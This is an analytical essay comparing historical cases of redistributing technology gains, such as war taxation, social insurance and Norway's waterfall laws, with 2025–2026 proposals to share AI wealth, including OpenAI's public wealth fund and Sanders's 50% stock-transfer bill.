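Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation* suggests that bargaining power may explain these taxes as well as fairness does. Mass armies needed millions of young men, more than the rich could supply. On this view, ordinary people could demand a lot in return, for much the same reason that dockers could. Neither explanation easily accounts for what happened after the wars. The top American rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam.

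Governments also needed to repay enormous war debts, and taxing the rich may have been the easiest way to do it. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) separates the debt explanation from the fairness one by comparing places within Britain, since the debt was national but deaths varied locally. It matches the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to parliamentary constituencies. In elections from 1918 to 1935, the left-wing vote share was 0.47 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point in the death rate of local conscripts. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, particularly Conservatives.

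The electoral effect was modest. Tchaouchev calculates that death rates about 3 points higher would have given the left only 91 more seats across seven general elections in 509 constituencies. He says his evidence does not rule out debt as a cause, though it makes it hard to attribute the taxes to debt alone.

War raised top tax rates more in some countries than in others. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's tests, mobilisation raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point in others. In another version of the test, the gap was much smaller and could be due to chance. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found that countries whose buildings and machinery were badly damaged in war raised taxes on the rich much less, because their governments wanted to encourage investment in rebuilding.

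More recent wars have produced fewer taxes on the rich. According to EUIdeas' *Who should pay for the COVID-19 crisis?* (2021), progressive taxes were the standard result of armed conflict until the end of the Cold War but not afterwards. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined 100 countries from 1990 to 2020 and found that those in conflict tended to pay for their armed forces with indirect taxes, such as taxes on goods.

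War explains why governments taxed the rich so heavily better than it explains the institutions in the table, such as pensions and union rights. Germany's insurance laws, Norway's first waterfall laws and the New Deal all came in peacetime. So did the American income tax of 1913, although it raised little money until the First World War.

Technology may also have contributed to the wars' effect on taxes. Scheve and Stasavage point out that railroads made it possible to move and supply mass armies, and that precision weapons later made such armies less useful. If they are right, railroads did more to raise taxes on the rich by making mass armies possible than by angering farmers.

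### Does only violence reduce inequality?

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality have come only from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics. He gives little weight to pensions and elections unless they follow one of these. He told the New Statesman (2017) that automation could make inequality worse.

Chinese records seem to show a similar pattern over 2,000 years. An article in Asia Times compares officials' pay with peasants' incomes, both measured in rice. The gap tended to widen as new technology spread and to narrow during wars and rebellions, partly because governments cut officials' pay. But peasants usually became poorer during those conflicts too, so a narrower gap did not mean they had received a share of the gains from technology.

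Scheidel collected many examples in which violence reduced inequality, but *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account* (Hoyer, 2018) argues that he did not systematically test his claim against the exceptions. Inequality fell sharply in Portugal during the Second World War, although the country largely escaped the fighting. It also fell for a time in several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s without a recent violent shock. *Review of Walter Scheidel's The Great Leveler* (Easterly, 2019) objects that peaceful growth in China and India has arguably reduced global inequality, even though inequality within many countries has grown.

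Waldenström (2024), in *Wealth and History*, doubts that lasting equality in wealth required wars or progressive taxes. He emphasises the gradual growth of ordinary people's homes and pension savings, and his estimates show similar trends in countries that stayed out of the world wars. When he counts rights to future state pensions as wealth, the richest 1% own about 20% of American wealth instead of 35%, and about 10% of Swedish wealth instead of 20%. A pension law that barely changes incomes at first can therefore give people substantial wealth decades later.

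### Industrialisation and imitation

Countries adopted social insurance at very different stages of development, which suggests that industrialisation alone did not lead to it. Collier and Messick (1975), in *Prerequisites Versus Diffusion*, tested the link in 59 countries, using the date of each country's first national programme of any kind. At that date, the share of workers in farming ranged from 9% in the United Kingdom to 91% in Saudi Arabia, and the share in industry ranged from 3% in El Salvador to 54% in Switzerland.

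Some development might still be necessary, since only six countries adopted social insurance with more than 80% of their workers in farming. But the minimum was so low that it explains little about when countries adopted it. Later adopters tended to be less developed when they acted, with a correlation of 0.61 between the year of adoption and the share of workers in farming.

Collier and Messick attribute much of this to imitation. Governments could copy an existing law before they had large factories or strong unions. Some wanted to look modern, and others wanted the contributions, which they could invest long before most pensions came due.

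Among the earliest adopters, however, less developed countries tended to act before more developed ones, a pattern that held until 1901. Germany began in 1883, before richer Britain introduced compensation for injured workers in 1897. Collier and Messick suggest that industrialists in the older industrial countries were more committed to keeping the state out of welfare. German rulers faced less resistance of this kind and had more interest in using welfare to win workers' loyalty. This could also explain why the United States, the richest country in the study, did not adopt a national programme until 1935.

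Among 34 countries with data, those that adopted social insurance earlier spent a much larger share of national income on it in 1960. The correlation between year of adoption and share spent was −0.81. This is consistent with programmes gaining defenders as they age, but countries willing to start early may have wanted to spend more anyway.

Imitation also complicates any comparison between countries. If Austria copies both Germany's factories and its insurance laws, factories and insurance will appear together in both countries even if neither caused the other. Statisticians call this Galton's problem. It affects these cases because Britain borrowed from Germany's insurance laws in 1911 and Norway based its oil policy on its own waterfall laws.

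### When employers wanted reform

Employers sometimes support reforms that appear to go against their interests. Oded Galor and Omer Moav's *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) argues that capital owners came to favour public schooling because it raised their profits. Early factory machines required little skill, and many mills employed children. Later machinery was worth more when educated workers ran it, but a firm that paid for a worker's schooling could lose that worker to a competitor. Tax-funded schools gave every firm skilled workers without any one firm bearing the full cost.

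Galor and Moav tested this with the Commons votes on the Education Act of 1902, which established publicly supported secondary schools in England and Wales. Members from counties whose industries needed more skills were more likely to support it, whatever their party. This fits the theory, but those counties also had more skilled workers, who may have wanted better schools for their children. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, long before it had much machinery, so industrial demand for skills can't be the only reason states educate people.

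Schooling is still an important form of redistribution, because a worker owns her skills and can take them to another job. But firms have less reason to pay taxes for schools if a machine makes skills less valuable.

Employers in other cases in the table also supported measures that gave them something in return. German steelmakers escaped lawsuits, and West Coast shipping companies won the freedom to use new machinery. These bargains moved some money to workers but left the ownership of firms unchanged. Most employers fought the Wagner Act and Sweden's wage-earner funds, which offered them no similar benefit.

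### Unions and left-wing parties

In power resources theory, developed by the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi and others, redistribution results from a long contest between classes. Employers get power from their property without organising, whereas workers have to combine in unions and parties. The theory therefore predicts more generous welfare states where unions and workers' parties are stronger and those parties govern for longer.

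The American cases fit this pattern well. Strong unions won payments from employers in the postwar decades, and new institutions became rare as union membership fell after 1980. Collier and Messick also cite research by Frederic Pryor that linked union strength to the timing of social insurance. But the American Federation of Labor, the country's main union federation, long resisted national unemployment insurance. It had reason to fear that workers who received government benefits would need a union less.

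Bismarck's laws are an awkward case for the theory that strong unions lead to redistribution, because opponents of organised labour wrote them. Norway's waterfall laws and Alaska's oil fund owed little to unions, and Sweden's wage-earner funds were abolished even though its unions were strong.

Governing parties appear to have had a limited effect on taxes. In Scheve and Stasavage's comparisons, top tax rates were 1.6 to 4.3 points higher under left-wing governments, but only one of the four estimates was clearly different from zero. The effect of mass war was at least three times as large. Unions probably mattered more for wages, as Farber and his colleagues' estimates for the United States suggest, and a country can reduce pay differences without changing its top tax rate.

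### When elites obstruct

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that powerful people may block a technology that makes their country richer, rather than allow it and tax the gains, because it might cost them their power and with it the ability to tax. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate them, because whoever governs next can stop the payments. In 2006 they added that elites are most likely to block change when they face some competition, but not much. Elites with no serious rivals can allow change safely, while those facing strong competition risk losing power sooner if they block it.

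The theory concerns new technology, but its distinction between losing money and losing power also helps explain which reforms met the strongest resistance. Swedish business tolerated very high taxes but fought the wage-earner funds intensely because Meidner's plan threatened owners' control. American utility owners likewise focused their opposition on the clause that would break up their holding companies.

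Elites also differ in their ability to resist. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised the tax burden on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This finding and Haffert's may both be right, although they seem to conflict because bombing ought to weaken the rich and make them easier to tax. A country can lose much of its housing and machinery while its richest people keep enough money to influence politics.

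Reformers often succeeded when elites were divided. British landowners helped pass the ten-hour day after quarrelling with manufacturers over grain tariffs, and both main parties were competing for working men's votes when unions won their rights. In the United States, a split among Republicans helped bring in the income tax. In Norway, landowners and foreign investors did not unite against the waterfall laws. These divisions often had little to do with the technology, which may be one reason the lags before reform vary so much.

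### Do institutions change after a crash?

Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes a more regular timetable of five technological revolutions since 1771. These were based in turn on mechanised cotton, steam and railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and computers.

Each technological revolution begins with an "installation period", when investors pour money into the new technology, inequality grows and a financial bubble forms. After the bubble bursts, there is a "turning point", when governments can change regulation and welfare to fit the new economy. If they succeed, a "deployment period" follows, in which the technology spreads more widely and more people benefit.

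American electrification and mass production fit Perez's account best. The crash of 1929 discredited financiers, and many New Deal institutions outlasted the Depression. Britain passed the ten-hour day in 1847, close to the turning point that Perez dates to 1848–50. The United States enacted an income tax in 1894, during her turning point of 1893–95, but the Supreme Court struck it down within a year.

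Many other reforms don't fit Perez's timetable. No crash preceded Norway's waterfall laws, and British unions won legal security more than twenty years after her nearest turning point. Computers are the hardest case for her theory, because neither the technology crash of 2000 nor the bank failures of 2008 led to anything like the New Deal. She left the end of the latest turning point open, which makes the theory difficult to disprove, since a delay of thirty years could count as part of the transition just as a delay of eight does.

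A crash can make reform easier by discrediting those in charge and creating an urgent problem, but other events can do the same. Groups with other goals can also use a crash, as American business did to win tax breaks for equipment.

### Three comparisons

Parliament passed the New Poor Law within two years of the Reform Act, so extending the vote is not enough if the new voters expect to pay for redistribution. This may also help explain why Scheve and Stasavage found no rise in top tax rates after universal male suffrage. It can't be the whole explanation, because by then many poor men could vote.

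Norway and the United States adopted hydropower at around the same time, but Norway acted before most private investors were established, while American states regulated companies that already owned the industry. Early action seems important, but Norway was also mostly restricting foreigners, and its towns were already building power stations.

In the 1960s, when fear of automation was widespread, West Coast dockers and low-income American families lived under the same federal government. The dockers could hold up changes their employers wanted, but supporters of the Family Assistance Plan, which proposed a guaranteed income, had no equivalent way to make the Senate act. The dockers were also asking for far less. A few shipping companies could pay them out of higher productivity, whereas the plan would have changed welfare and low-wage work across the country.

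### Which conditions recur

Leverage comes closest to explaining which cases redistributed the gains and which did not. In most of the cases where redistribution lasted, someone could harm the interests of those who refused it. Miners and dockers could stop work, German socialists could win seats, and Norway and Alaska could withhold access to oil. The people who lost routine jobs after 1980 could vote but could rarely cause much disruption by acting together. Farm labourers gained some leverage by rioting, but the government responded mainly with soldiers and courts.

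Sweden's unions are the clearest exception, since they had plenty of leverage and still lost. Leverage, like a political window, has to be judged by signs that observers could have checked beforehand, such as how much production a strike would stop or how many seats a party needed to pass a bill.

Some of the cases that redistributed also had a plan ready. Prussia's miners had used compulsory insurance for decades, and Congress had passed versions of the Muscle Shoals plan before Roosevelt took office. But Norway's government wrote its first waterfall law within days, and the Family Assistance Plan and the Swedish funds failed despite detailed plans. Vickers and Ziebarth argue that governments always have to improvise to some extent, because the effects of a new technology are hard to predict.

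Redistribution also requires someone able to collect the money. Employers could deduct contributions from German workers' pay, and coal companies could count the tons they mined. Orloff and Skocpol (1984), in *Why Not Equal Protection?*, attribute Britain's earlier start on pensions and insurance partly to its established civil service. American reformers at the time were still fighting political corruption and distrusted new spending programmes.

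But a capable state does not guarantee redistribution. Inheritance taxes were relatively easy to collect even in the nineteenth century, yet Scheve and Stasavage found no sign that universal male suffrage raised them either. The United States could have paid a guaranteed income in 1970. A plan and a means of collection therefore seem to be requirements for a reform rather than reasons it passes.

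Mass war, a financial crash, employers' support and a left-wing government each helped in some cases but was absent from others. A technology shock doesn't predict redistribution any better, because every case in the table had one, including those where no redistribution followed. The table can't show whether similar reforms would have come without new technology, because it contains no countries or periods without a shock.

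Any pattern in eleven rows could also be a coincidence. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with redistribution and is present or absent in each row by the toss of a coin. The chance that it would match the outcome in at least nine of the eleven rows is

(1 + 11 + 55) ÷ 2^11 ≈ 3.3%

That sounds small, but historians can propose many conditions. With ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one would fit this well is

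1 − (1 − 0.033)^10 ≈ 28%

The real risk is probably higher, because several of the countries copied one another and anyone choosing the conditions already knows how the cases ended. Small changes in how one counts the cases also matter. The dockers' agreement succeeded for senior men but failed for casual workers, and the American income tax counts as a failure in 1895 and a success in 1913.

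## Proposals to share the gains of AI in 2025 and 2026

Congress has not enacted any of the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI with the American public. AI companies made several of them, and a senator made the boldest, which would give the public half of every large AI company. AI has not yet changed most people's incomes. By late 2026 it had made many shareholders richer without causing mass unemployment, and the best-known AI developers were losing money.

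### Jobs, profits and share prices

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count leaves out reduced hiring but may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market as of July.

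OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But some of their suppliers, such as the chip designer Nvidia, earn very large profits. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres.

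So far the gains from AI have appeared mainly in share prices. Eight companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Share prices can fall before the expected profits arrive, as they did after the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Most of the proposals are meant to address a combination of large profits and mass job loss, which has not yet occurred.

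### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper on how governments should prepare for AI that outperforms the smartest people. It proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper also covered taxes on robots, benefits that expand automatically and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

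OpenAI left open where the fund's money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested an answer in 2021. Companies above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. After *n* years, the original owners would have

0.975^*n*

of the company, so their part would fall to half in about 27 years. Unlike Meidner's plan for Swedish companies, this would apply whether or not a company made a profit.

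OpenAI compared its ideas to the New Deal, which it described as a response to electricity, the combustion engine and mass production. That description leaves out the Depression, which did more than electrification to bring about the New Deal's main reforms.

Critics mostly doubted OpenAI's commitment rather than the idea of a fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called its ideas "exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", as the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. He wanted the industry to put its lobbying money behind such policies. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation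 and had raised more than $100 million by June.

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, objects that the fund would tie social programmes to the industry's success. People whose payments depended on AI companies' share prices would have a reason to oppose rules that might lower those prices. Investing widely, as OpenAI suggests, would weaken this objection but not remove it.

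### Voluntary public stakes

President Trump told reporters on June 5, 2026 that the government might take stakes in AI companies on the public's behalf. The stakes would be voluntary. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He later said that if the companies gave something back, "the public will become very rich" (Fortune, 2026).

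The government had already made some such deals. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) lists an $8.9 billion investment in the chip maker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries special rights over the company's decisions. Trump also proposed a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but his administration had made little progress on it by July 2026, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

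In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and wanted other leading AI companies to make similar gifts, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relates. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, which found no indication that the other companies had agreed. Among about 342 million Americans, that comes to

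$42.6 billion ÷ 342 million ≈ $125 each

If the government paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, each person would get about $6. The public would become rich only if many companies gave much larger stakes or if OpenAI's value grew many times over.

The company might gain more from the deal than the public would. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* lists government contracts and Trump's goodwill as other possible motives. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow.

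Thomson Reuters reports a similar objection from the policy analyst Tad DeHaven, who argues that the government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns. It also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. A contributor to Tech Policy Press favours small stakes without votes in companies that benefit from public computing, defence contracts or similar support. Without votes, officials couldn't run the companies, but the government would still profit from a higher share price. A voluntary stake could therefore entrench the companies that donated it if it led officials to write rules protecting them from competition.

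### Sanders's 50% stock tax

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a compulsory version on June 18, 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. It counts receipts from data centres, chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, so it would reach well beyond chatbot developers.

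Each company would pay in newly issued shares rather than cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. The original owners would keep their shares, which would then represent half of the company. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI operations, and the fund would take half of those. The bill would give companies 90 days to make the separation, according to a summary titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

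The fund's half would never shrink, because each time a company issued shares to raise money or pay its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Private owners would therefore bear all of the dilution. If a company sold new investors a 10% stake, the original owners' stake would fall from 50% to 40%, compared with 45% if the fund shared the dilution.

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party. The representatives would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of profit. Sanders wants the public to be able to block harmful uses of AI, which a cash payment would not allow. But in 2026 Republicans held both posts that would supply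 the lists, so he would have had little influence over who used that power.

### What the Sanders dividend assumes

The bill allows Congress to pay out 5% of the fund's average market value each year, after administrative costs. Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that this would start at more than $1,000 per person. Before costs, the calculation is

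$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020

The $7 trillion is half the value of the companies' AI businesses at June 2026 share prices. The fund would be worth that much only if investors valued the businesses as highly after the government had taken half the shares and gained the power to put other goals ahead of profit. If their total value fell by 40%, the fund would be worth $4.2 trillion and the payment would be about $610.

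The fund would also need cash for the payment, because the bill bars any payout that would require selling shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and admitted that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because private shareholders would own half the shares. Fast-growing technology companies usually pay out much less than 5% of their value. If the AI companies paid out 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person.

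Altman's 2021 tax would avoid this difficulty because companies would pay it in shares. If it covered the same companies, they would hand over 2.5% of $14 trillion in the first year, also $350 billion. The public would receive the full amount even if no company paid a dividend, but people who needed cash would have to find buyers for their shares.

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would lose income. The fund would also start with only AI company shares, whereas Norway's oil fund invests in thousands of companies around the world.

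### Objections and constitutional doubts

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) says that the new shares could dilute workers' pension savings, so the public would be funding part of its own gain. But the rich own most shares, so an equal payment to everyone would still favour poorer people. Axios also doubts that large technology companies could cleanly separate AI from the rest of their business.

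R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill would deter innovation and give China the lead in AI. The argument is stronger for future companies than for existing ones. Taking half of an existing company can't undo the investment that built it, but a start-up would know that it would lose half its shares once its AI sales passed $200 million. A company with $199 million in sales would owe nothing, so many start-ups would have a strong reason to stop growing or sell abroad.

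The American Action Forum worries about putting government representatives on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids using the fund's votes to coordinate rivals, but this rule would be hard to enforce because the representatives would all have the same official goals.

DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders answers in the bill's opening findings that AI is a public resource because its value comes from humanity's writing, art and research. That is a reasonable argument for some public claim, but it doesn't establish why the share should be half. AI companies' value also depends on chips, engineers and investors' money.

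The Congressional Research Service warned in August that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, but it did not specify the grounds. They might argue that the transfer takes private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. They might also argue that it is a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. The Supreme Court struck down the income tax on that ground in 1895, and the rule may still cover a tax on stock. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, which is exempt from that rule, but a court might not accept the label.

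### Payments that wait for job losses

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would begin only if AI harmed workers. His *AI Is Moving Fast* lists possible triggers, such as a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, or rapid productivity growth without new jobs, but gives no figures for them. An ageing population also lowers the share of people in the labour force, so someone would have to judge how much of any fall was due to AI.

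Part of the money would come from warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives the government the right to buy 5% of its shares at three times today's price. If the company's value rises to $5 trillion, the warrants are worth roughly

5% × ($5 trillion − $3 trillion) = $100 billion

If the company's value reaches only $2 trillion, they are worth nothing. The public would collect only if the company became enormously successful, which is when Bores expects displaced workers to need the money most.

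He would also tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that developers charge for. Bill Gates supports a token tax too, and the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his firm would pay 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported a bill that would use such a tax to fund jobs. The tax would raise little at present. OpenAI and Anthropic together had sales of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. A 10% tax on all those sales would raise about $11 billion a year, or $32 per American, even if customers did not cut back.

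Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would also begin with modest measures and add larger ones if job losses grew. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends better statistics, tax incentives for employers who keep their workers, and wage insurance. Under wage insurance, someone who lost a $60,000 job and took one at $45,000 might receive half the difference, $7,500 a year, for a time. If AI permanently reduced demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains.

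Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to three levels of unemployment: roughly 5%, roughly 10%, and unprecedented. The rate in November 2026 was below all three. Unemployment may be a poor signal, because routine workers' pay fell behind for decades after 1980, even in years when unemployment was low. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends also watching wages and the labour share. The company has committed $350 million to research and fellowships, or about $1 per American.

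Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Amodei also warned in January that if billionaires don't support a good version of higher taxes, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". Bismarck introduced social insurance for a similar reason, but he faced a growing socialist party, and no comparable movement yet threatens the owners of AI companies.

### Polls, campaign money and votes on data centres

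Nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund in a June 2026 poll by Verasight. Support was still 64% among people told that Sanders backed the idea (Diamant 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). However, agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and few participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiments would even sign a petition.

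Bores lost his Democratic primary on June 23. Leading the Future had spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the result as a simple victory for that spending. His defeat is weak evidence of how voters viewed the AI Dividend, because they were weighing many issues.

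The industry was also divided. By late June, political groups concerned with AI had spent more than $50 million on the year's elections, nearly $28 million of it from groups favouring stronger safety rules, according to Fortune (2026). Across 35 races, AI companies had gained little from the spending.

The clearest votes came in November, on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Amodei had argued in June that hostility to data centres was largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

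If he is right, the votes reflect some of the same discontent as the Verasight poll. They can also stop construction, which gives towns some leverage over companies that need land and power. But the measures mostly restrict building rather than share income, and a company that one town rejects can look for another.

### Four years after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, in late 2026, there was still no major institution for redistributing AI's gains, but four years is short compared with most of the earlier lags. Even 2022 may be too early a starting point, since few businesses depended on AI then.

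The Sanders bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) listed no later action as of that summer. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In August, Steptoe (2026), a law firm's selective list of federal AI bills, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. Britain launched a £500 million public fund for AI start-ups in 2026, but mainly to reduce its dependence on foreign AI.

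Congress had already created one way for more Americans to own shares, for reasons largely unrelated to AI. A 2025 tax law puts $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts hold index funds. If a fund follows the S&P 500, more than $400 of each $1,000 goes into eight large companies with AI businesses. Anthropic proposes opening accounts of this kind to more people and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies directly.

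## What the cases imply for when to act on AI

Governments have missed the chance to claim a share of the AI industry before it became valuable. Norway claimed its seabed in 1963, before anyone had found oil there, but by June 2026 investors valued the AI businesses that Sanders's bill covers at about $14 trillion. Most of the profits that AI developers hope for and the job losses that workers fear have not come yet. Acting before they do might be easier, because owners have less to defend and workers can still strike. But nobody knows which companies will earn the profits, and people have wrongly predicted before that machines would end work.

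### What an early claim costs

Bores argued that the political window would close once a few companies had grown extremely rich and replaced many workers. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that Americans should own part of the AI economy before a small group has secured the gains.

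Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of being worth $5 trillion in ten years and will otherwise be worth nothing. Investors who want a return of 10% a year would value it today at

0.1 × $5 trillion ÷ 1.1^10 ≈ $193 billion

If the government takes a tenth of the shares now, the owners lose about $19 billion, compared with $500 billion if it waits and the company succeeds. The advantage of acting early is political, because owners will fight harder over the larger sum. The public gets no bargain on average, since its early stake would turn out worthless nine times out of ten.

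Norway's waterfall laws fit this reasoning, since they spared companies that had already developed their falls. Norway could still tax oil heavily after production began, but only because it had kept the power to change the terms. A government that doesn't yet know what to demand from companies could start by securing the power to make demands later. In the United States, that might mean settling whether Congress can tax holdings of stock, as the Sixteenth Amendment settled that question for income.

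AI companies have so far had trouble turning money into political control. Political groups concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost. Bores lost too, although a network that favours stronger safeguards spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. These results count against the idea that AI money already decides elections. They are weaker evidence about lobbying, or about what companies could do with profits many times larger.

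### When owners no longer need workers

Much of the leverage in the historical cases came from workers' power to stop work. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI could take this power away. Factory owners accepted public schools and health care partly because they needed skilled, healthy workers, and compromised partly because strikes were expensive. If AI and robots did the work, neither reason would remain. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

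Some workers might gain leverage before most lose it. If AI did nine-tenths of a company's work, the few people doing the rest could still stop the company by striking, much as workers at a few General Motors plants did in 1937. But the miners' and dockers' unions used such power mainly for their own senior members, so a small group of indispensable engineers might not do much for everyone else.

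The dockers' example supports bargaining early, since they settled before containers threatened most of their jobs. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes strengthening workers' position now. Employers would have to tell staff how they use AI and consult them before introducing more of it. Unions would gain new bargaining rights, and workers would sit on company boards. A levy would pay for training, legal help or union membership. However, a right to negotiate gives workers little leverage once their employer can manage without them. They would need to use it before then to win something that outlasts their jobs, such as shares or a pension fund.

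People also have leverage that doesn't depend on having a job, such as the ability to oppose data centres. CSIS counts $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in one quarter of 2025. It proposes that companies seeking major federal permits and support should give local schools and businesses cheap access to some of their computing capacity. Norway's hydropower licences similarly require cheap electricity for nearby municipalities.

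Unemployed people can still vote, but Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, worry that governments would pay citizens less attention if most revenue came from AI companies instead of taxpayers. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it has collected enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. However, it was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work.

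### Would AI make revolt more likely?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's simplest model, revolt pays when the share of income going to the rich, *θ*, is larger than the share a revolution would destroy, *μ*. Automation would tend to raise *θ*, which makes revolt more attractive. But the model assumes that a revolt succeeds. Let *s* be the chance of success, and suppose that people who rebel and fail end up with nothing. Revolt then pays when

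*s* × (1 − *μ*) > 1 − *θ*

If the rich receive half of all income and a revolution would destroy 30% of it, everyone else needs at least a 71% chance of success to gain from revolting. If automation raises their share to 80%, a 29% chance is enough. So the rich would have more reason to make concessions, unless they could use AI to push the chance of a successful revolt below 29%.

Carvalho thinks they might. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems helped suppress it. AI could also raise *μ* if rebels were likely to wreck the data centres or couldn't run them afterwards.

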